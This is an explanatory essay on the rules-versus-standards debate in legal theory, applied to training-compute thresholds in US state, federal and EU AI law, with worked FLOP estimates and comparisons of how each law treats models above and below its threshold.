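# Rules versus standards and training-compute thresholds in AI law

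## Rules, standards and training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a law attaches a consequence to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have adopted thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations to identify the most capable general-purpose models. If a threshold is conclusive, crossing it settles the model's legal status without further judgment by officials. A threshold can instead serve as a filter, so that crossing it only starts an inquiry or raises a presumption, and someone must still make a decision about the model itself.

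Legal theorists have long debated this kind of choice as one between rules and standards. A fixed speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they produce the wrong result in some cases. Standards can fit individual cases better, but people learn for certain what a standard requires only when somebody applies it. Much of this work concerns drivers, chemical firms and airline pilots, but a good deal of it also applies to AI developers.

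### When the law gets its content

Writers use "rule" and "standard" loosely. The most useful definition comes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes them only by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, so only the facts remain to be found afterwards. A court or agency works out the content of a standard when applying it to a case. "No driving above 55 miles per hour" is a rule, because the court only has to establish how fast the car was going. "No driving at excessive speed" is a standard, because the court must also decide what speed was excessive on that road on that day.

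The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer draws the same contrast from the official's point of view. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he imagines a police officer who may ticket all drivers above 55 miles per hour and nobody else. She measures speeds but does not decide which speed is unlawful or which circumstances excuse a driver. If she were told instead to "ensure safe driving", she would have to decide both.

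Rules and standards differ in degree, according to how much of a law's content people know before they act, and a statute's wording can mislead about this. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) gives the example of a law that bans the release of "hazardous" substances without naming any. The law is worded as a standard, but if everybody knows that courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, firms are in nearly the same position as if the statute had listed them.

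Kaplow's economic analysis follows a legal command through three stages. A rule usually costs more than a standard at the first stage, when the law is made. To write a rule, a legislature or agency has to find out, at public expense, how harmful the conduct is and agree on a line before any case arises, while a standard postpones that work.

In the second stage, people decide how to act. A firm's lawyer can look up what a rule requires, but under a standard the lawyer has to study earlier decisions and guess what a court would say, and the firm pays for that work. The third stage is enforcement, and the court and the parties share its costs. The parties dispute the facts under both rules and standards, but under a standard they also dispute what the law requires, and that dispute recurs in the next case unless an earlier decision has settled the point.

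A rule costs the lawmaker a lot once, while a standard has smaller costs that recur with every decision and dispute. Rules are therefore better suited to frequent, similar conduct. Kaplow uses the example of hazardous chemicals. If thousands of firms discharge the same solvent, one study by a regulator saves each firm from commissioning its own and each court from hearing experts on toxicity. If a single laboratory uses an odd compound once in ten years, a study in advance is probably wasted, and it is cheaper to wait to see if anything goes wrong.

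The simplest version of the argument fits in one line. Eric Posner, a law professor, sets it out in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), for the case in which nobody takes legal advice under either form. Write R for the one-time cost of making the rule, E for the cost to the courts of judging one accident under a standard, and N for the expected number of accidents. The lawmaker should choose the standard if

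R > N × E

and the rule if the inequality runs the other way. With invented figures, a rule that costs $2 million to research and a court inquiry that costs $50,000 break even at 40 accidents. When people do take advice under both forms, their legal fees under the standard join the right-hand side, which favours the rule further.

Rules also affect conduct, which can matter more than the legal bills. Because it costs less to find out what a rule requires, people are more likely to know and follow it. A standard that a court would apply perfectly does little good if firms cannot tell beforehand how the court will rule. The lawmaker therefore has to count the accidents that a known rule would prevent as well as the legal fees it would save.

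Posner doubts that any legislature can do this calculation. It would need to know the cost of making the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident among informed and uninformed people. He argues that a legislature that had held enough hearings to learn all that would also know enough to write the rule, and would never need a standard. If it held narrower hearings, it would first have to decide whether those were worth holding, which raises the same problem again, without end. He adds that real courts and legislatures mostly copy what came before them. His objection is fair if the model is meant to calculate an answer, but weaker if it is used as a list of questions. For AI, those questions are concrete: how many training runs the law will cover, how alike they are, and how much a developer would do differently if it knew its status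 early. Frontier training runs are few, so the argument from frequency is weaker for them than for speeding.

### Detail is a separate choice

The usual complaint against rules is that they can be over-inclusive, covering cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to cover, or under-inclusive, missing cases that the purpose gives reason to cover. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds onto it. A standard such as "responsible drivers only" seems to avoid both mistakes.

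Kaplow thinks this comparison is unfair. People compare a simple rule with a complex standard, then attribute the standard's better fit to its being a standard rather than to its extra detail. But Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if someone simply asked it what tax was appropriate. Standards can also be crude in practice, because a court hearing a modest negligence claim will not commission many expert studies or weigh every conceivable factor. Lawmakers therefore have to choose both how much detail the law should have and whether to supply that detail before or after people act.

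In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver supposes that a regulator wants airline pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. He words that aim in three ways, and a drafter could word the aim of an AI law in three matching ways. The table shows Diver's versions beside an invented set for AI. Each AI version requires the developer to have outsiders test the model before release, and only the trigger for that duty changes.

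| Form | Who may not fly an airliner | Which models need outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Anyone past a sixtieth birthday | Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Standard | Anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Any model that poses an unreasonable risk of large-scale harm |
| Detailed rule | Anyone whose age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match a row in a set of tables | Any model whose training compute, scores on hacking and biology tests, number of users and so on match a row in a set of tables |

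Diver judges such formulas by three qualities. A formula is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The age limit is about as transparent as law can be, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should stop. "Unreasonable risk" is short and seems congruent, but two examiners may read it in opposite ways. The tables are objective and may sort pilots well, but they are hard to use. The AI versions have the same strengths and faults, except that a score on a hacking test, unlike a pilot's age, depends on who measures it and how.

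Diver doubts that one of these formulas can be repaired with a piece of another. Exempting "reasonably healthy" sexagenarians from the age limit brings back the vagueness. Exempting those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk" (age, alertness, experience) helps only slightly if nobody knows how much each factor weighs. More broadly, he argues that precision replaces mistakes by officials who misread a vague formula with mistakes by drafters who draw the line badly. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, used the pilots' age limit as the first example in a statement on how specific agency policies should be. It admitted that advice is harder to give once one accepts that specificity has a limit.

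Kaplow's two choices, applied to Diver's pilots, allow a fourth possibility that the table leaves out, a simple standard. For example, a medical board might be required to ground pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" but have time to check only their age. It would make the same mistakes as an age limit, and pilots would learn of them later than they would under the limit. Similarly, an AI regulator with power to judge "unreasonable risk" could make the same mistakes as a compute threshold if it had few staff and did little more than look up each model's training compute. A threshold's misclassification of some models is therefore, in the first instance, an argument for a more detailed test, and a further argument is needed to show that the test should be a standard.

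Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the choice of how detailed the law should be, but this still leaves one argument for standards. Even a detailed rule can use only what its drafter knew. Diver notes that rulemakers cannot foresee every situation, that amending a rule is costly, and that society bears the losses until the rule is amended. If the features that make a model dangerous change from year to year, an official who examines a model afterwards can use information that no drafter could have had. How much this matters for AI depends on how quickly training compute becomes a poor measure of danger, which is a factual question.

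Detailed rules also take effort to learn, though this burden falls unevenly. Kaplow's example is a complicated set of rules about which roads lorries may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers have no need to learn these rules and never do. The benefit comes from the few who carry such loads every week and do learn them. Likewise, only a small, well-advised group would need to learn a detailed rule for the largest AI models. Kaplow adds that precision is more valuable when a decision governs future activity, as granting a licence does, because the decision then affects that activity directly as well as through people's expectations of the decision. Placing a model in a regulated class before its release also governs future activity.

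### Rules that hold, and rules that give way

Kaplow defines a rule by when its content is fixed. His definition does not cover how firmly officials should stick to that content when it produces a foolish result. Schauer addresses that question by defining a rule as an entrenched generalisation.

Every rule of the kind Schauer has in mind rests on a justification. The justification for the driving age is that only responsible people should drive, and the age is a generalisation about who is responsible. An official can apply the justification directly and let a mature fifteen-year-old drive, in which case the age was only a rule of thumb. Or she can treat the age as a reason in itself and refuse, even though she agrees that this applicant would be safe. On Schauer's account, there is a rule only in the second case, because a rule exists to the extent that officials follow it even where it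 fits its purpose badly.

His harshest example is *United States v. Locke*, a Supreme Court case about a statute that required certain papers to be filed "before December 31". The drafters had plainly meant the end of the year, but the Court applied the words as written and held that claimants who filed on December 31 were late. If a compute threshold were conclusive in this way, a developer whose model was slightly above it would be in the claimants' position, however harmless the model.

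A poor fit does not by itself make a rule defective. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book, stresses that for him a counterexample raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it, and keeping it can be right. The two kinds of misfit are also not quite symmetrical. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed". Admitting a well-behaved guide dog corrects the rule's over-inclusion, and few people would object. Using the sign to keep out bears and pigs corrects its under-inclusion, but seems to give the doorman more power. Schauer warns that this intuition depends on a particular view of which official mistakes are worse. For AI models, the corresponding acts are exempting a harmless model above the compute threshold and covering a dangerous one below it, and a law can allow either without the other.

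A presumptive rule falls between a rule that always holds and a rule of thumb. It applies unless someone shows sufficient reason not to apply it. Schauer thinks most law in the systems we know best works this way. Courts usually follow the recognised rule even when they dislike the result, but occasionally they do not. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had murdered his grandfather to stop him changing his will. Nothing in the statute on wills barred the young man from inheriting, but the New York court refused to let him.

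A presumptive rule may save officials no work, because if any case might be the exception, they seem bound to examine every case in full. Ruth Gavison addresses this problem in *The Role of Rules* (1991), a comment on Schauer's article, by separating what the right answer is from how much an official must investigate before giving one. Officials need a strong reason to depart from a presumptive rule, and a slightly better result is not enough. But they need not search every case fully for such a reason, and may follow the rule unless something in the case suggests that they should look further. Gavison says a complete inquiry every time would be extremely wasteful, especially if most inquiries end by confirming the rule. Legal philosophers still dispute whether following a presumptive rule really differs from judging each case carefully and giving some weight to having a rule.

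Applied to a compute threshold, her two questions require the drafter to decide how strong a developer's reason must be to escape the presumption, and who has to notice that such a reason may exist. Diver's puzzle about exceptions also applies, because the ground for escaping a presumption must itself be a rule or a standard. An exception worded "unless the developer shows that the model scores below 40 per cent on the following test" is predictable, while one worded "unless the developer shows that the model poses no serious risk" requires the full inquiry for every developer that applies. Diver expected petitions for waivers to use up many of the resources that a standard would have needed from the start.

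How officials apply an exception matters as much as its wording. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set an age limit of 60 for airline pilots but let them petition for exemptions, so the limit was presumptive as written. In 1990 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, cautioned the agency that the limit was not "sacrosanct and untouchable". More than a decade later, in *Yetman v. Garvey*, the same court found that the FAA was still treating the limit as conclusive by refusing all exemptions, and upheld the refusal.

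### Counting training compute

The AI models at issue consist of parameters, which are numerical values that the developer's software adjusts as it feeds data to the model. For a language model, the data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing each token during training requires calculations with the parameters, and training compute is the total of those calculations. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips mostly use.

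For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The formula ignores some smaller calculations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only those parameters.

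Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times a threshold of 10^25 and well under half of one at 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, models of very different sizes can have the same total. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after about 16.7 trillion tokens, and one with 200 billion reaches it after half as many.

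FLOP, an amount of computation, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have taken about 200,000 of these chips one week, or 20,000 of them ten weeks. In practice it would have taken longer, because chips in a real training run fall well short of their rated speed. A law can also set a limit in FLOP per second, but such a limit applies to a data centre rather than a model. A data centre running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^25 operations in under 28 hours.

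A compute threshold looks like the age limit in Diver's table, a single figure with a plain meaning, but it is slightly less clear than an age. Heim and Koessler note that there was no standard method of measuring training compute when they wrote. They did not think the choice of method critical, because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year and small differences in counting would soon matter little. They paid more attention to which compute to count. After the main training run, developers refine a model with further training, which can improve its abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. This further training used little compute itself, usually around 1 per cent of the main run and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They therefore recommended counting only the main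 run. That recommendation depends on further training continuing to use so little compute, and a drafter who wants a threshold that can be applied without further judgment has to specify which operations count.

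## What existing AI laws make the number do

Compute thresholds differ far more in their legal consequences than in their figures. An American who invests in a Chinese AI company may break the law because of how much compute the company used for training. In the European Union, a company whose model exceeds the threshold can still try to persuade officials that the model belongs in the less regulated class.

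These laws differ in whether crossing the compute threshold automatically triggers a legal status, whether the developer can contest that status, whether an official can apply it to a model below the threshold, and what people must do or stop doing once it applies. Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test case because its training compute lies between 10^25 and 10^26.

### An investment ban

The US Treasury's outbound-investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The rule's scope section, in *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, divides covered transactions into two groups: "notifiable" ones, which investors must report to the Treasury, and "prohibited" ones, which they may not make.

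For AI, training compute can determine whether a deal is prohibited or notifiable. According to *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, a deal is banned if the Chinese company develops an AI system using more than 10^25 operations of training compute, or more than 10^24 if the system is trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein sequences. Below these limits, a deal is notifiable if training compute exceeds 10^23 operations.

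The ban requires no further judgment about the AI system. The Treasury does not have to show that the system is dangerous, and the investor cannot avoid the ban by proving the system harmless. If a Chinese company had trained Llama 3.1 405B, an American fund could not have taken a covered stake in it, regardless of the model's capabilities. The Chinese developer has no procedure for contesting the result, since the rule binds the investor.

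The number alone still does not decide a case. The rule excepts some kinds of investment, including most purchases of publicly traded shares, and the Treasury Secretary may exempt a transaction in the national interest. Both depend on the deal, not on whether 10^25 was a fair measure of the model. The investor's knowledge also matters, and the regulation has separate sections on the knowledge standard and the meaning of "knowledge" (text in WilmerHale, 2024). An investor may have to estimate training compute that the developer has never published. The word "primarily" in the biological limit also leaves room for dispute when a developer trains a model on both protein sequences and ordinary text.

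Small systems can also fall under the ban through a test that doesn't depend on compute. An investor may not back a company if its AI system is designed exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if the company intends it for one of those uses. A small face-recognition model trained with 10^20 operations would be covered if the company meant it for mass surveillance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Restrictions on Investments in China to Be Imposed Jan. 2* explains that either certain end uses or a specified quantity of computing power will also trigger the duty to notify. The Treasury can therefore reach smaller systems without designating particular models.

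These figures come from the 2024 rule and may change, because in December 2025 Congress gave the programme a statutory basis and directed the Treasury to write new regulations.

### The order that introduced 10^26

The figure of 10^26 entered American law in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used a standard to describe the "dual-use foundation models" it was concerned with. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a rule proposed to carry out parts of the order, contains a version of the definition. It covers models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. One example is making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons. A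 company about to start a training run could not have known whether its model would fit this description.

The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions under which companies would have to report. Until the department did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

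Companies with models above the threshold had to report to the government even if no one had found the models dangerous, and the order gave them no procedure for arguing that a model was harmless. They had to disclose their training activities, how they protected the model's weights (the parameters that make up the trained model), and how it had performed in safety tests. They did not have to change the model or delay its release. The threshold worked mainly as a filter, meant to give officials the information they needed to judge whether a large model was in fact dangerous. The Commerce Department could change the reporting conditions for everyone, but the order did not provide for extending them to an individual smaller model.

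President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted permanent conditions.

### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois have since put the same figure into statutes. California acted first, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. Illinois became the third state when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as sharing a core template, and their definitions are worded almost identically.

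SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one is a "frontier developer". If that developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer".

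Only the number separates a frontier model from any other foundation model. The acts do not base the status on a test of what the model can do, and they offer no procedure for a developer to leave the class by showing that its model is safe. A developer could still argue that it used too few operations, or that its model is too specialised to count as a foundation model, which may well be true of a very large model that only predicts the weather. It would have to make those arguments to a court if the attorney general sued.

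A company can count as a frontier developer before its model counts as a frontier model. Under the California and New York acts, a frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used "or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. A company that begins a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer on the first day, although no frontier model exists yet. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the reference to intent and covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using that much compute. The result is probably the same, but a developer with an unfinished run has slightly more room to dispute its status under the Illinois wording.

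No official in any of the three states can bring a model below 10^26 operations into the class. Llama 3.1 405B stays outside, even if it later proves dangerous. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Only the legislature can widen the class, although a state department must advise it every year on updating the definitions. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving smaller foundation models.

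California's act protects whistleblowers who assess and manage the risk of serious incidents at a frontier developer. They may warn the authorities about a grave danger from any of the company's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold, because the whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models, not just frontier models. These provisions apply only if the company has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold.

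### What follows from the state definition

Crossing 10^26 by itself brings fairly light duties. Before or when it releases a frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a short report with seven items, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

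Most of the other duties also depend on revenue. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also regularly give the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The compute number determines whether a model is a frontier model, but only part of what its developer must do. Whether the developer can be fined also depends on its revenue. California's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* restricts its penalties to the same group, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois bill, as engrossed by the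 Illinois General Assembly, had the same limits. If a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes nothing about it, it breaks California's law but does not face the civil penalty. A company with $2 billion in revenue that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under California's act if it has never trained or begun training a larger model.

Although the number is conclusive, applying these laws still requires judgment. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer is the first to judge whether a particular model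 poses such a risk. If it concludes that the model cannot cause such harm, the model is still a frontier model and the developer must still publish the summaries. In Kaplow's terms, the laws use a rule to determine which developers they cover and standards to govern much of what those developers must do.

### How New York and Illinois changed the template

New York reached this definition in two stages. The version that the governor first signed, in December 2025, relied less on the number of operations. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. The act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted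 if its own compute cost more than $5 million, even if its training compute was far below 10^26 operations.

Lawmakers replaced those provisions in early 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's law on which models are covered. Removing the cost condition and the distillation clause made coverage depend more on the compute number. A foundation model above 10^26 is now a frontier model regardless of its training cost, and a small model that has learned from a frontier model's output appears to be outside the act unless its own total exceeds 10^26. The distillation clause had addressed this known kind of under-inclusion with a further rule, without giving any official discretion, and the amended act has nothing in its place.

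The final New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly allow it to classify a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model.

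New York and Illinois add a requirement that California lacks. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the cost of running the scheme. In New York, failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The threshold therefore helps determine whether the activity is legal, as it does under the Treasury's rule, but here the developer can make it legal by filing and paying. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the state does not use it to approve models or judge their safety.

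Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company, sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and publication. The audit brings outside judgment into the scheme for the first time, but only about the developer's compliance, so an auditor who thought a model harmless could not remove it from the regulated class.

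### The European presumption

The EU AI Act uses its training-compute threshold to support a standard. All providers of general-purpose AI models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, and providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have more. Under Article 51, a model is in this smaller class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which officials or the provider evaluate with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

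Under Article 51, a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption would cover a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official web version of the act as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. A provider that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify long before training ends. The duty also covers a model below 10^25 that has high-impact capabilities, because such a model meets the standard without the presumption. A model below the threshold can therefore be in the class even if no official has acted.

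With its notification, the provider may argue that the model should not be in the class. It has to show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model is in the class. On Gavison's account, a drafter must decide how strong a reason is needed to displace a presumption and who has to find it. Article 52 requires a strong reason and makes the provider find it, so the Commission does not have to search every large model for signs that it is harmless.

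The article is less clear about what the provider has to disprove. A model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the provider's arguments have to concern risks. Article 3(65) connects the two by defining systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations but performs far below the leaders can therefore make the obvious argument that the model lacks those capabilities. It is harder to say whether a provider could admit that its model matches the leaders and still avoid classification, perhaps because few people use it. The definition mentions reach, which helps the provider, but the number of users is not obviously one of the model's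 own characteristics.

The EU AI Act uses a clear rule to put models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, but a standard to decide which of them can leave it. This creates the problem with exceptions that Diver described. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider's request to leave the class, and it does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. Whether providers can rebut the presumption in practice will depend on how the Commission uses this power. The FAA's age limit for pilots also allowed exemptions, but for years the agency granted none.

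### Designation below 10^25

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may issue a warning when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission may also designate a model that presents systemic risks if it learns of the model without having been notified.

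Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. Some describe how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, which the Commission may also estimate from cost, time or energy use. Others concern what the model does, including its inputs and outputs, benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy and the tools it can use. The rest concern its reach, including the number of registered end-users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Training compute is one criterion among several, and the annex gives no formula for weighing them, so for this group of models the law is a standard with a list of factors.

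A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52 does not expressly give the same right to a provider whose model crossed 10^25 and that failed to rebut the presumption. On the wording alone, a designated model has a clearer way out of the class than one that entered because of its training compute.

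Article 55 requires the provider of a model in the class to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties do not depend on the provider's revenue. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class.

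The EU amended the act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals cite late technical standards for high-risk AI systems and higher compliance costs than expected. It also prohibits AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 52. The notification requirement, the provider's right to contest classification and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold are therefore unchanged.

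### From most to least conclusive

The EU act lets officials exempt individual models above its compute threshold and add others below it. The state laws allow neither. The Treasury's rule also covers smaller systems if they are intended for certain uses, but it does not exempt a larger system for being harmless.

The table ranks the laws by how much legal effect crossing the compute threshold has before anyone examines the model. The Treasury's ban comes first because crossing the threshold makes a deal it covers unlawful, while the heavier duties and the penalties in the state laws also depend on revenue. If the table ranked the laws by how they treat models below the threshold, the state laws would come first, because only crossing the threshold can bring a model into the class they regulate.

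| Law and number | Does status follow automatically? | Can the developer contest it? | Can the law reach models below the number? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury ban: 10^25, or 10^24 for mainly biological data | Yes, for deals the rule covers | No, though the Treasury may exempt a deal in the national interest | Yes, through tests of intended use | The American investor may not make the deal |
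| California, New York and Illinois: 10^26 | Yes, for any foundation model | Only on the facts | No | Publication and incident reports for all; safety frameworks and civil penalties only above $500 million in revenue; yearly audits in Illinois |
| Treasury notification: 10^23 | Yes, for deals the rule covers | No | Yes, through tests of intended use | The investor must report the deal |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025: 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Yes, until the Commerce Department set other conditions | No | Only by changing the conditions for everybody | The developer had to report on training, security and test results |
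| EU AI Act: 10^25 | No, the number raises a presumption | Yes, by showing that the model presents no systemic risks | Yes, through the capability standard or by designation | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

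## The case for letting the number decide

A developer has to make its most expensive decisions about a frontier model before the model exists. It secures chips and power, gathers data, chooses a design and then trains for weeks or months. If it learns afterwards that the law imposes duties on it for the finished model that it did not plan for, it can't recover the cost of the run.

The main argument for a conclusive threshold is that a developer can tell before training which legal class its model will fall into, because it chooses the size of the run and can estimate the compute in advance. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a company planning to use 6 × 10^25 can leave the extra duties out of its budget. A company planning to use 2 × 10^26 can pay for them or shrink the run. If the law instead covered models that pose an "unreasonable risk", both companies would have to predict what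 their models could do and whether an official would consider the risk unreasonable. Compute estimates can also be wrong, but the developer controls how much compute it uses.

Russell Korobkin argues in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) that people who have to guess what a standard requires make two opposite mistakes. Cautious people avoid useful conduct that the standard allows, such as driving at a normal speed on an empty road. Others interpret the standard in their own favour. In experiments that Korobkin cites, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they had been assigned. A developer might likewise cancel a harmless training run or convince itself that a dangerous one is reasonable. Korobkin does not claim to know which mistake is more common.

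Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) that a multi-part qualitative test for deciding which models to regulate would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They don't estimate the size of that effect, but it is plausible that uncertainty would deter a company about to commit large sums.

Hindsight adds to the risk, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Korobkin therefore expects courts to condemn some conduct that was reasonable at the time. A compute threshold avoids this bias, since an accident can't change the number of operations in a training run. This advantage matters less if officials classify a model before its release, when no accident has happened to bias them. Like Diver, Korobkin accepts that a rule can go out of date quickly where technology is changing.

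### A speed law without a number

Montana tried a pure standard for speeding, the usual textbook example of conduct that suits a rule. According to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an article from the local radio station KMPT, the state had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until a national limit of 55 miles per hour took effect in 1974. Montana went back to the old standard in 1995, after the national limit ended.

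One morning in March 1996, Rudy Stanko overtook a highway patrolman on a rural road. The patrolman followed him for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. It was daylight, the road was dry and nearly empty, and Stanko's sports car was almost new. But the road was also narrow, hilly and winding, with no shoulders and some frost damage. Two juries convicted him under a statute that required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road and the view ahead.

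The Montana Supreme Court decided his appeal in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). During the argument, the court asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful where Stanko was driving, and he could not give one. The court then asked about a new car on a dry, clear interstate with light traffic. He replied that it would depend on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgment. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, none with specific guidance on what speed broke the law.

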